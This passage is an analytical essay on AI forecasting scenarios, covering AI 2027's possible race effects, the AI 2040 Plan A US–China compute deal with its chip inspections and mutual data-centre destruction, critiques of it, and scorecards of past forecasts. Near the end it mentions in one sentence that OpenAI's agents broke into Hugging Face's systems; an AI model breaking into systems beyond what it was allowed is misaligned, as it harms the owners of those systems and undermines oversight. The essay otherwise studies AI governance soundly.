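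For example, two people aged 30 and 60 might each predict in 2000 when AI will arrive, both expecting to live to 80. If each wants to see AI before dying, the younger might say 2045 and the older 2015. If both tend to say "in about twenty years", both will say 2020. The older person's answer is similar in either case, but the younger person's differs by 25 years, so a sample with people of different ages can distinguish the two explanations.

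Armstrong and Sotala found no cluster of predictions just before the predictors' expected deaths. The most common predictions, from experts and non-experts alike, put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The accusation that people time their predictions to fall within their own lifetimes therefore fails as a general rule, although it might be true of some individuals.

Other motives could explain why predicted dates were often about twenty years away. Such a date is close enough to attract attention and funding, but far enough away that the predictor won't look foolish soon. This explanation would need its own test, such as checking whether people who depend on such funding choose these dates more often than people who don't.

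### Could a scenario help cause an AI race?

Some critics worry more about the effects of scenarios than about the motives behind them. If AI 2027 persuades governments and companies that a race is under way, they may race harder. Kokotajlo told Sun that this worry keeps him up at night a bit. He expects AI companies to use the scenario to raise money, and to cite China or a careless rival as a reason to cut corners on safety.

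He answered that the companies are rationalising what they already want to do and would find another excuse without AI 2027. He also argued that the benefits are worth the risk, because people need to know where AI is heading if they are to change course. He compared silence to seeing that a bus is heading for a cliff and not mentioning it, in case the driver speeds up.

These answers are in tension, since one depends on the scenario having little influence and the other on it having a lot. They are compatible only if the scenario changes the minds of the public and officials but not of the companies. Companies that made up their minds years ago may be unmoved, but the effect on officials is harder to predict. A minister who reads AI 2027 might seek a treaty with China or might conclude that their own country must win, and Kokotajlo's argument doesn't establish which is more likely.

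Sun also asked whether training on stories like AI 2027 might lead AI systems to seek power. Kokotajlo took this less seriously. He agreed that companies should remove such stories, but said that nobody should trust an AI whose safety depended on what it had read. He compared it to finding raccoons in a moon rocket's machinery, where the engineers should take them out but the astronauts still shouldn't get on board.

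The worry that AI 2027 could help start a race is an objection to publishing the scenario, not to its accuracy. If it did help start a race, its forecast of one would become more accurate. If it worked as a warning instead, people would avoid the disaster and the forecast would look wrong. Anyone who scores the scenario later should therefore ask whether it influenced the events it predicted.

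## What must a scenario show when it recommends a plan?

AI 2027 may have influenced governments by accident, but people write plans in order to influence them. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, which Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in October 2025, proposes a way to check whether a plan would work if governments tried it.

The method is simple. Someone who favours a policy tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, no government, company or person could do better for itself by acting differently, given what everyone else is doing. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious fault. The group lists six kinds:

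| Fault | Example | What goes wrong in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Applause lights, or appeals to values nobody opposes | "Democratic, multinational development of AGI" | The writer has no details beyond the slogan |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as after earlier waves of automation | AI can learn the new jobs too |
| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | Nobody has decided what the winner does next |
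| Optimistic assumptions and ignored incentives | An international safety agreement | Countries that wanted to race look for a way out |
| Inconsistencies | A US–China pause before the superhuman coder | The technology to verify it doesn't exist yet |
| Missing the main problem | Making AI companies liable for harm | OpenBrain must still choose between a dangerous Agent-4 and losing its lead |

In the essayist Gwern's example about beating China, America gets AGI a year before China does. It could then hack Chinese laboratories, threaten air strikes, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until China catches up. Someone who wants to win the race should know which of these they have in mind.

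The pause in the table comes from the group's drafts of *AI 2040: Plan A*. The writers wanted America and China to stop before either had a superhuman coder, then noticed that neither country could have checked whether the other had stopped. They then added a crash programme for developing verification technology to the scenario, and gave this technology a higher priority in their real policy work.

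The liability example is more debatable, as the group acknowledges. Liability could work well if the main danger is misuse, because courts would still exist afterwards and could make the company pay. It could also be useful as part of a larger package. For a modest policy like this, the group suggests finding a future in which it makes a difference, then asking how likely that future is and how much the writer had to change their usual forecast to reach it.

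A commenter objected to the equilibrium question because leaders sometimes act out of ego, and an insult on television might change American policy more than any national interest would. The group allows such exceptions if the writer explains them. The question is therefore more useful for finding who would have a reason to cheat than for predicting what a particular president will do.

### Four costs

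The AI Futures Project admits four disadvantages of testing policies by writing a scenario. Readers may argue about minor details, because a story doesn't mark which parts are uncertain or important. Busy officials may not have time to read it. Being concrete may make writers more confident even though they are still confused about the parts they skipped. The fourth disadvantage, which the group considers perhaps the biggest risk, is becoming too attached to one scenario, since even a best guess may be unlikely. The group therefore recommends policies that would also work in many other futures.

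Footnotes and summaries can reduce the first two problems, but the other two are harder to fix because the person writing the story usually wants the policy to succeed and can choose a future that suits it without noticing. Scenario scrutiny can expose a bad plan but can't show that a plan is good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint that a builder submits with a bid. A city can reject a bid that has no blueprint, but shouldn't accept a bid just because it has a blueprint.

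### The deal in AI 2040

In *AI 2040*, the group applied the method to its own policy. The American presidential election of 2028 is mostly about AI, and the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. Superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, comes in 2040. The deal works roughly like this:

1. Countries declare their AI chips and stop training new models while they negotiate.
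2. Inspectors track the chips. Only a few companies design or make advanced ones, so the two governments can control the new supply. Most existing chips are in huge data centres, and sales records lead to many of the rest. The group estimates that inspectors would find 98.5% of them.
3. The chips go to data centres that both sides can inspect.
4. Companies start training again, but they must publish their algorithms. The participating countries, called the Consortium, ban the algorithms they consider too dangerous. They also set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it over time.
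5. Around 2035, AI matches the best human experts at almost everything, and the Consortium stops nearly all further increases in capability. Researchers use these AIs to work on alignment.
6. Around 2040, people give AIs they trust the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while humans continue to run ordinary policy.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* calls the deal "trustless", meaning each side can check the other instead of having to trust it. Regulators also learn from published research what they are regulating. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way the Consortium would decide on its rules.

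The deal also needs a penalty for cheating. Under "mutually assured compute destruction", America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. The chips run only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from the rival country. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops sending the messages and destroys the cheater's data centres.

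Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons why the plan doesn't stop AI for fifty years. First, an agreement might not last that long. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Second, better technology might let someone train dangerous AI on a few hidden computers. Third, China might keep the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss, which the AI Futures Project thinks could give it a decisive lead after somewhat more than a decade.

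### What is recommended and what is predicted?

The plan presents carrying out the deal as a recommendation and the effects that follow as predictions. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the text, says that America makes only good decisions because the authors decided it would, whereas other countries follow their interests. He also says that the intelligence explosion comes soon after the 2040 handover partly to keep the story moving. He thinks people should wait until 2100 if trustworthy AIs advise it.

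| Part of the scenario | Status |
|---|---|
| America proposes the deal, and the Consortium tracks chips and publishes research | Recommendation |
| America governs wisely from 2029 to 2040 | Assumption |
| China accepts the deal because it benefits | Prediction |
| The economy grows extremely fast after the deal | Prediction |
| AIs receive final authority in 2040 | Recommendation once people can trust them; the year is a guess |
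| Superintelligence follows almost at once | Choice made for the story |

The scenario assumes that America makes good decisions, which breaks the group's own rule that every actor should follow its incentives. This is partly unavoidable, because a scenario that describes a plan for the American government has to assume that the government adopts it. But that only justifies assuming one decision in 2029. The scenario also assumes that the winners of the 2032 and 2036 elections will keep the deal, and it needs to give them a reason to.

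The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader version of this complaint in "Selective Optimism", which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in his survey of reactions. The AI Futures Project had paid Ngo to criticise its drafts and asked him to publish his remaining objections when the scenario came out. He calls the plan an optimistic forecast, by which he means something between a forecast and a set of recommendations. He says readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept, and which they dislike but included for realism.

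His main example is the handover of power in 2040. It might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the one they thought would persuade the most people. Ngo would prefer a much slower handover, because most citizens couldn't understand and consent to such a change within a couple of years. According to Mowshowitz, the authors would prefer a slower one too. *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that they seem careful not to call the handover wise. So the scenario, which is supposed to show what should happen, takes the year in its title from an event the authors expect more than they want.

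Ngo also objects to the speed of the supposed slowdown, which fits five centuries of progress into five years. He argues that almost nobody has asked for such speed, and that a safety group presenting it as the realistic option may make slower, better options seem impossible. He advised removing every date after the deal.

Thomas Larsen, a co-author, answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement that separates hopes from realistic expectations. Mowshowitz defended the dates, arguing that a story needs them and that critics would have mocked a plan without any. Both replies have some merit, but a supplement doesn't help people who hear only the title, as the late note about AI 2027's modal year showed. Larsen and his co-authors could have kept the story's dates and put a condition next to each, such as the tests an AI must pass before it gets any authority.

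They already do this in places. In *Plan A*, a follow-up post named after the plan, Larsen (2026) explains that companies resume training in January 2030 only because the Consortium has become confident that nobody can steal model weights. The pause could continue if the Consortium clearly lacked that confidence, and this condition is more useful to a government than the date.

Ngo's other main objection is that the plan treats a race with China as the normal course of events, which could help cause one. He expects AI to disrupt politics inside both countries so much that their leaders become cautious anyway. Larsen replied that people in Washington already talk about a race, so a plan that ignored this would not persuade them. But he also wants someone to write a scenario in which America regulates its own companies first and seeks a treaty later if it still needs one.

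### Davidson's dry tinder

Researcher Tom Davidson supports the basic idea of the plan but thinks it could make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares it to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wooden buildings. The deal holds back software but lets computing power grow, so if it collapsed, companies could use all of that power for an intelligence explosion.

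The paper projects that computing power will grow about 100-fold from 2030 to 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. It estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The first 100-fold increase is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would be 5², or 25, times as fast in 2033. The total increase by 2040 is 10,000-fold, or four tenfold increases, which would make it 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

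Larsen gives a newer estimate of six instead of five, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. Since the calculation raises this number to the fourth power, small differences grow:

| Speed-up from ten times as much computing power | Length of a one-year explosion in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 30 days | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 8 | 6 days | 2 hours |

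The figures for 2040 are shaky because they assume that the fourth tenfold increase helps as much as the first, and some experiments take time however many chips are available. But Davidson's objection would still hold if the explosion took 30 days rather than two hours, because governments would have little time to detect cheating, agree on what it means and act. A cheater could also use all the published algorithms that the Consortium had banned.

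The plan would meet this danger by destroying the cheater's data centres, but Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might take days to notice a violation, and by then the cheater could have copied its new AI elsewhere. It might also have sent troops to guard the data centres or secretly disabled the shutdown mechanism in its chips. A third power would make enforcement harder still, because if Europe catches up, America can reach only some of Europe's data centres and must rely on China to destroy the others.

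His greatest doubt is whether the other side would choose to strike, as the plan requires. In nuclear deterrence, America doesn't attack Russia because it expects Russia to strike back. The same logic would stop China from destroying America's data centres, because America would then destroy China's.

If America cheated and China struck, China would also end up further behind. In the scenario, each country keeps some chips in storage, out of its rival's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. By 2040 China has a bit more than half as much computing power as America. After the strikes only the stored chips remain, and China has a tenth as much as America. To stop America from rebuilding, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy, and America could do the same to China. Davidson suggests letting reliable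 AI systems bomb the data centres of a country that breaks the treaty, without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy.

Forethought's alternative is to begin by halting chip production and factory construction, while letting AI improve slowly through better software. Governments could later allow more chips if software turned out to be the riskier route. Switching the other way would mean destroying data centres and factories that people depend on. Davidson admits that his version has drawbacks. Large models that reason in readable text are probably safer than small ones that use neuralese, and better software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do. He isn't sure which version is safer, so he prefers to start with the one that is easier to reverse.

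Davidson raised the problem while the plan was still a draft, and the authors made mutual destruction central to the deal largely because of it. After publication, Larsen said a version that limits computing power would be easier to enforce and that he would like to see someone write it out in full. His response doesn't explain why the authors recommend the other version or who would carry out the strike.

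How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without a deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if the deal holds until 2040 and 60% if it collapses. If h is the chance that it holds, the total risk is 0.05h + 0.6(1 − h). Someone who expects a 50% risk without any deal should favour the plan if h is above 18%, while someone who expects a 10% risk should favour it only if h is above 91%. They could therefore disagree about the plan even if they agreed on every detail of the verification system.

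### Is it a deal at all?

The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* asks how governments would settle disputes. Treaties normally include a procedure for this. The World Trade Organization, for example, rules on trade disputes so that the stronger country doesn't always win by making threats. In Plan A, most countries must generally agree that a training method is unsafe, with votes weighted by bargaining power, and the leaders of America and China may have to argue it out. If they fail to agree, the only other tool the plan describes in detail is destroying each other's data centres.

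One author replied that transparency and deterrence alone would be an improvement on the present. But the critic's point was about getting governments to sign. A government is unlikely to give its rival the power to cripple its economy without knowing what happens before the rival uses it.

If one country's economy came to depend much less on AI chips than the other's, that country could also use the power to gain an advantage. It could accuse its rival of cheating, then destroy both countries' chips. A dangerous AI experiment is also harder to recognise than a missile launch, which radar can detect. The Consortium would often have to rely on experts who disagree.

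The critic doubts that China would want the deal, because it might not believe that it was losing. America's AI models were perhaps eight months ahead, but China led in batteries, industrial robots and electricity. The author accepted that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, and added that America would then have more. But both countries must want the deal at the same time. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that this may never happen, because the concessions that would attract China, such as access to algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that such a deal would be hard to find, but points out that many peace treaties looked impossible until the two sides signed them.

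The critic also worries about privacy. Inspectors could read most of what passes through the data centres, and by the 2030s that might include almost everything people do with AI. The plan protects some of this use by forbidding companies to keep the data. It sets the limits in units of the H100, a widely used AI chip. At most 100,000 units worldwide can run with full protection, 100 million with partial protection and 100 billion with none. Full protection would then cover about one unit in a million.

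The author answered that surveillance would probably be worse under most of the alternatives, since fewer companies would control AI and the public would see less of what they did. The author also conceded that the plan would still work reasonably well with much more private use, which shows that the tight limits are not a critical assumption. But another participant pointed out that two governments able to agree on Plan A could just as easily agree on Plan A without the privacy rules, and both would gain power by doing so. This objection raises the group's own equilibrium question, and the author replied only that a group of governments, some of them democracies, would be less bad than a single dictator.

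### What if the economy grows slowly?

In Plan A, the American economy roughly doubles every year even during the slowdown. The government pays each citizen a dividend that rises from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By comparison, Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reports that Davidson predicted growth of up to 30% a year in a 2021 paper, and that Ben Jones, an economist asked by the paper's publisher to review it, considered even that implausible.

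Many economists expect "weak links" to hold growth back, because an economy needs many kinds of work and the slowest kind limits total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* describes a model by Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which output is only 4% higher by 2040 and explosive growth might not become noticeable until after 2100.

A simplified case shows why the predictions differ so much. Suppose every product needs the same mix of tasks, and workers can move freely between them. If AI does half of the work for free, people can all work on the other half, and output doubles. If it does 90%, output rises tenfold. For output to double every year for five years, a 32-fold increase, AI and robots would have to do about 97% of the work. An AI that did every office job perfectly would fall far short of this if people still had to build houses and look after patients.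 The forecast therefore depends heavily on how soon robots can do physical work.

Mowshowitz thinks the scenario's growth forecast is too optimistic, but that the plan would survive much slower growth. Slower growth might even help by making the threat to destroy robots more believable, since destroying them would cost less if they made up a small part of the economy.

Slow growth would, however, make the dividend harder to fund. *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that the deal's political support depends on the dividend, because voters may turn against the deal if a few companies keep all the gains. If weak links also protected most jobs, people would need the dividend less. The plan would be in most danger if AI took many office jobs while the economy grew too slowly to pay for the dividend. The scenario should test the plan against that case, since both economists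 and AI optimists could consider it possible.

### What a plan owes its readers

A plan should start from politics as it is and explain why the people in power would take the first step. In AI 2040, alarming AI incidents and an election about AI come before the deal, which offers some explanation. Larsen admits that American governance is further outside the group's expertise and that the group is especially uncertain about this part. A better version would track those who would lose from the deal, such as chip companies and AI investors, in as much detail as it tracks the chips. Davidson points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on chip exports, and it would fight much harder against a treaty that put its products at China's mercy.

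Readers also need a fair comparison with other plans. The scenario describes four:

- Plan B, in which America sabotages China's AI projects to gain time
- Plan C, in which the leading company uses up its lead on safety work
- Plan D, a race to superintelligence
- Plan S, a halt to frontier AI development for at least several years

The authors sympathise with Plan S but think a halt would be hard to negotiate and would not last. That may be true, but Plan A assumes a wise American government, and a fair comparison would assume the same for Plan S. Larsen says he wants competing scenarios for Plan S, for limits on the number of chips and for a single international AI project. Those scenarios would make such a comparison possible.

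Authors who describe their plan succeeding should also describe it failing. The scenario considers some failures, including aggressive Chinese cheating and officials who approve an unsafe AI. Authors should also estimate how likely the plan is to fail. If the deal had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. If the yearly chance of collapse were 10%, its chance of surviving would be 31%. The aftermath of a collapse would then matter about as much as the outcome of a successful deal, or more.

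Stopping conditions tell a government when to change or abandon a plan. One could be based on the estimate that inspectors can account for 98.5% of the chips. If they could account for only 90%, a secret project might have 10% of the chips instead of 1.5%, or almost seven times as many. Using Larsen's figure of a sixfold speed-up for every tenfold increase in chips, a rough calculation suggests the project would run about 4.4 times as fast, so ten years of secret work would take a little over two. The Consortium should therefore decide before it starts what share of missing chips would end the deal.

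Conditions for starting a plan can also help. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, isn't sure whether superintelligence is close. He suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree now on events that would justify one, such as unemployment above 25%. Both sides could accept this, since supporters expect such events and opponents don't. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep to the agreement, since people have often ignored warning signs they had called red lines. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks that trying it might produce enough evidence to persuade leaders to switch to Plan S. The plan would then have to specify what evidence would justify the switch.

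This doesn't necessarily show that Plan A is worse than its rivals. Larsen argues that other proposals are hard to assess because nobody has worked through them in similar detail, so their contradictions stay hidden. *AI 2040* asks critics to compare Plan A with the best existing plans, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy" in which nobody makes hard choices. A critic may find ten faults in a detailed plan and none in a two-page one only because the short plan left out the parts where its faults would have been. Krier, for example, prefers to rely on trial and error, and he should have to say what happens if people can't undo the first serious error.

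But this answer works only against vaguer plans. It doesn't work against Davidson's version, which is specific enough to compare step by step, or against a critic who thinks signing the deal would be worse than doing nothing. Scott Alexander himself calls the middle of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy" about problems that AI solves easily. That part needs the same scrutiny as the competing plans.

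## Which parts of earlier scenarios came true, and which failed?

Nobody can check *AI 2040* against events for years, but the years described in some older scenarios have already arrived. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one of these, *What 2026 looks like*, in August 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Its correct predictions are one reason people take *AI 2027* seriously, and its mistakes show which parts of a scenario deserve the least trust.

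### Kokotajlo's story from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote the story one year at a time, covering 2022 to 2026, much as he and his co-authors later wrote AI 2027. He didn't expect every detail to come true, but he knew of no other story that was as detailed and clearly more plausible.

Jonny Spicer's *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the scenario's claims about 2022 to 2024. Kokotajlo reviews the whole scenario himself in an interview with the magazine Asterisk, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). The table lists some of the main claims.

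| Field | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Text predictors become chatbots, then write "notes to self", then work in groups of agents | Right, and roughly on time |
| Technical | The largest training run of 2024 takes about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations | About right |
| Technical | Companies create agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on maths, coding and web research |
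| Economic | By 2023, AI revenue pays back training costs within about a year | Right |
| Economic | In 2024, hype fades and chatbots stop gaining users quickly | Wrong |
| Economic | In 2024, new factories ease the chip shortage | Wrong |
| Economic | In 2026, AI assistants take off and hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, with no effect on GDP | Mostly right, though Kokotajlo now puts the number of users in the billions |
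| Political | The United States and China fight over chip restrictions in 2024 | Right, but the fight began in 2022 |
| Political | AI propaganda grows enormously | Much less than he expected |
| Political | The internet splits into separate ideological systems | Wrong |

Kokotajlo says he reasoned from each technology to the obvious next step and was somewhat lucky with the exact years. He has no such method for politics. He had noticed that technology companies openly favoured the left when they moderated debate, and he expected AI to make this bias more effective until conservatives built their own internet. Instead, many companies stopped favouring the left, and some backed Donald Trump.

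He concedes that his prediction about propaganda was basically wrong, but adds that the effect could be as large as he predicted without anyone noticing, because people who run bot farms don't publish their results. That is possible, but the prediction shouldn't earn even partial credit if nobody can measure the effect.

Spicer scored 35 claims. His own totals contain a small addition error, which this table corrects.

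| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| All three | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

Accuracy fell as the story moved further from 2021, as Spicer had expected. He also rated how hard each claim was to predict, from 1 for something generally known to 5 for something no trend pointed to. The claim that "the hype is building" in 2022 was much easier to get right than the size of a training run three years ahead. Every claim he marked wrong had a difficulty rating of at least 3.

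For comparison, Spicer cites a report by the research group Arb that scored the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's predictions on the same scale, which gives 2 points for a correct claim and 1 for a partly correct one. Asimov averaged 0.82. Spicer gives Kokotajlo an average of 1.43, though the counts in the table work out to 1.34. Both figures are much higher than Asimov's, but Spicer calls the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead.

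He spent about an hour on his scores and relied mostly on intuition. He also changed several of them after feedback from Lifland, Kokotajlo's co-author, so the evaluation is not fully independent. Reviewers can also disagree about the same prediction. Spicer counted the prediction that in 2024 "we don't see anything substantially bigger" among the most impressive, but Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models that year.

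### How the authors graded AI 2027

AI 2027 contains more numbers, which makes it easier to score. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) measured how fast AI was progressing compared with the scenario. If AI takes twelve months to reach a level it reaches in six months in the scenario, the pace is 50%.

In February 2026 they concluded that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Individual results varied a lot:

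- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, the scenario had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025. The leading company in the scenario got there in June.
- The supply of computing power was mostly on pace, but the authors' best guess was that no company had completed a much larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

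The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo first averaged within each category of prediction and then across categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging all the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. For example, if ten predictions about chips run at 90% of the expected pace and one about research runs at 10%, the average of the eleven predictions is 83%, but the average of the two categories is 50%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, although this made their scenario look worse. In July 2026 they added that newer data put the figure nearer 75%.

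Whether the forecast looks accurate also depends on which version of it is checked. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical fast run of the original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. The forecast therefore looks accurate when judged by the model but too fast when judged by the curve.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, delays grow over time. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, this would take from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors got mid-2028 to mid-2030. At 75%, without that allowance, the range is roughly mid-2027 to late 2028.

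They also judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace. For example, the scenario had companies advertising agents as personal assistants in mid-2025 and struggling to get many people to use them, and both happened. Descriptive predictions are easier to grade generously than numerical ones. For instance, the scenario also has coding agents taking instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The authors saw little of this but still thought the prediction was right in spirit.

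### The measure that lagged behind

An average can also hide the most important number. AI 2027's later chapters depend on AI speeding up AI research, an effect often called uplift, but uplift progressed at only about 17% of the scenario's pace. Benchmarks and data centres kept up with the scenario much better, which raised the average.

The authors answer that the low figure comes mostly from a mistake about the starting point. When they published AI 2027, they thought AI was already speeding up research more than they now believe it was. Suppose they had expected the speed of research to go from 1.1 times normal to 1.3 in a year. Later they decide that it really went from 1.0 to 1.13. Measured from the original starting point, it has covered only 0.03 of the expected 0.2, or 15%. Measured from the corrected one, it has covered 0.13, or 65%. (These numbers are invented.)

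This is a fair account of the growth rate, but the level of uplift also matters. An AI that makes research 1.13 times as fast contributes less to the next AI than one that makes it 1.3 times as fast, regardless of what the forecasters initially believed. Uplift estimates are educated guesses, because nobody can observe how fast a company would have moved without AI.

Better evidence came out on November 5, 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. In AI 2027's timelines model, algorithms account for half of progress, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve about three times as fast, which is the scenario's figure for January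 2027.

So the measure that lagged furthest behind may have caught up. But METR's estimate is very rough, not all of the speed-up comes from AI, and Anthropic removed the most important data from the report because it considered them commercially sensitive. An Anthropic co-founder agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it is hard to tell by how much. Many forecasts still changed because of the report. Kokotajlo again expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, while Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research that year at somewhat below 50%.

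### Who expected too little?

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasters generally expected too little of AI, unlike AI 2027 with its 65%. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compared about 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
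| Score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced maths, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
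| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (AI 2027) | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |

Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders mostly overestimated it. The largest error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. An AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

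He attributes his errors to two causes. First, AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Second, he misjudged how scores rise. On the curve he describes, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one sooner than it seems.

Todd compares stated numbers with outcomes and, for five of his own formal forecasts, checks whether the result fell inside his range. Three did, and the other two were much too low. He doesn't apply a formal scoring rule to all the groups, and he chose which forecasts to discuss.

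Checking the forecasts in October 2026 also favours Todd's conclusion. If AI has already passed the level predicted for the end of the year, the forecast was too low, but no forecast can be shown to be too high until the year ends. For this reason, Todd's one forecast that may have been too optimistic, $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, could not yet be judged. His comparison should therefore be repeated in January 2027.

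The surprises are also correlated. If AI in general improved faster than expected, forecasts about maths, programming and time horizons would all fail together, so six misses of this kind are closer to one large miss than to six independent ones.

Todd is also too generous to company leaders. He calls them only a little too optimistic, and says readers would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18. But if something takes 18 months instead of six, progress is at a third of the promised pace. AI 2027, which Todd himself considers one of the most accurate forecasts, was much closer, with progress at 65% or 75% of the pace it predicted.

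He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. People who underestimated what AI could do could therefore still be right about its economic effects, which benchmark results don't measure.

### Predictions that AI would stall

Sceptics also make detailed predictions, some with dates. Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) lists about twenty in response to AI 2027. He expects large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to level off by the end of 2027, because he thinks they can do only "shallow" thinking, such as recall and step-by-step logic. He thinks jokes, business ideas and scientific breakthroughs need "deep" thinking, in which the unconscious mind explores many paths at once and finds new connections.

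Lunt's deadline is more than a year away, but some of his predictions already look better than others:

| By the end of 2027 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI is still not meaningfully improving itself | METR's report on Anthropic points the other way |
| People broadly agree that large language models are levelling off | The faster trend since 2024 has continued |
| AI produces no important scientific breakthroughs except by accident | In serious doubt, if the mathematical results hold up |
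| AI can beat many video games it hasn't played before | On course, with long games already beaten |
| Nothing particularly scary happens | Depends on what counts as scary |
| There are no useful humanoid robots beyond demonstrations | Open |
| No spies steal model weights, and the president doesn't seriously discuss nationalising AI | Open |

A prediction that something won't happen can fail early but can't succeed until its deadline, so an early count is unfair to Lunt, just as Todd's is unfair to optimists. Lunt deserves credit for publishing a list that could be shown to be wrong, and he says openly that he is guessing from his experience as a programmer. But he included several phrases that nobody can score. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, and people still disagree about whether this was alarming.

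Even if Lunt's other predictions prove right, that wouldn't necessarily show that his view of AI was more accurate than AI 2027's, because AI 2027's own median forecasts for a superhuman coder were also later than 2027. The two sides differ in their predictions about levelling off and self-improvement, and Lunt's predictions on these are going badly.

AI's progress at video games also surprised people who follow AI closely. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave an 80% chance that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of 2026. In June, Anthropic's Fable model finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. Predictions made with 80% confidence should fail about one time in five, so a single miss is normal.

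The reasons given for a sceptical forecast can also become outdated before the forecast date. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* lists weak scores on the ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as its first reason. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series. The forecast may still prove correct, but it would need a new reason to support it.

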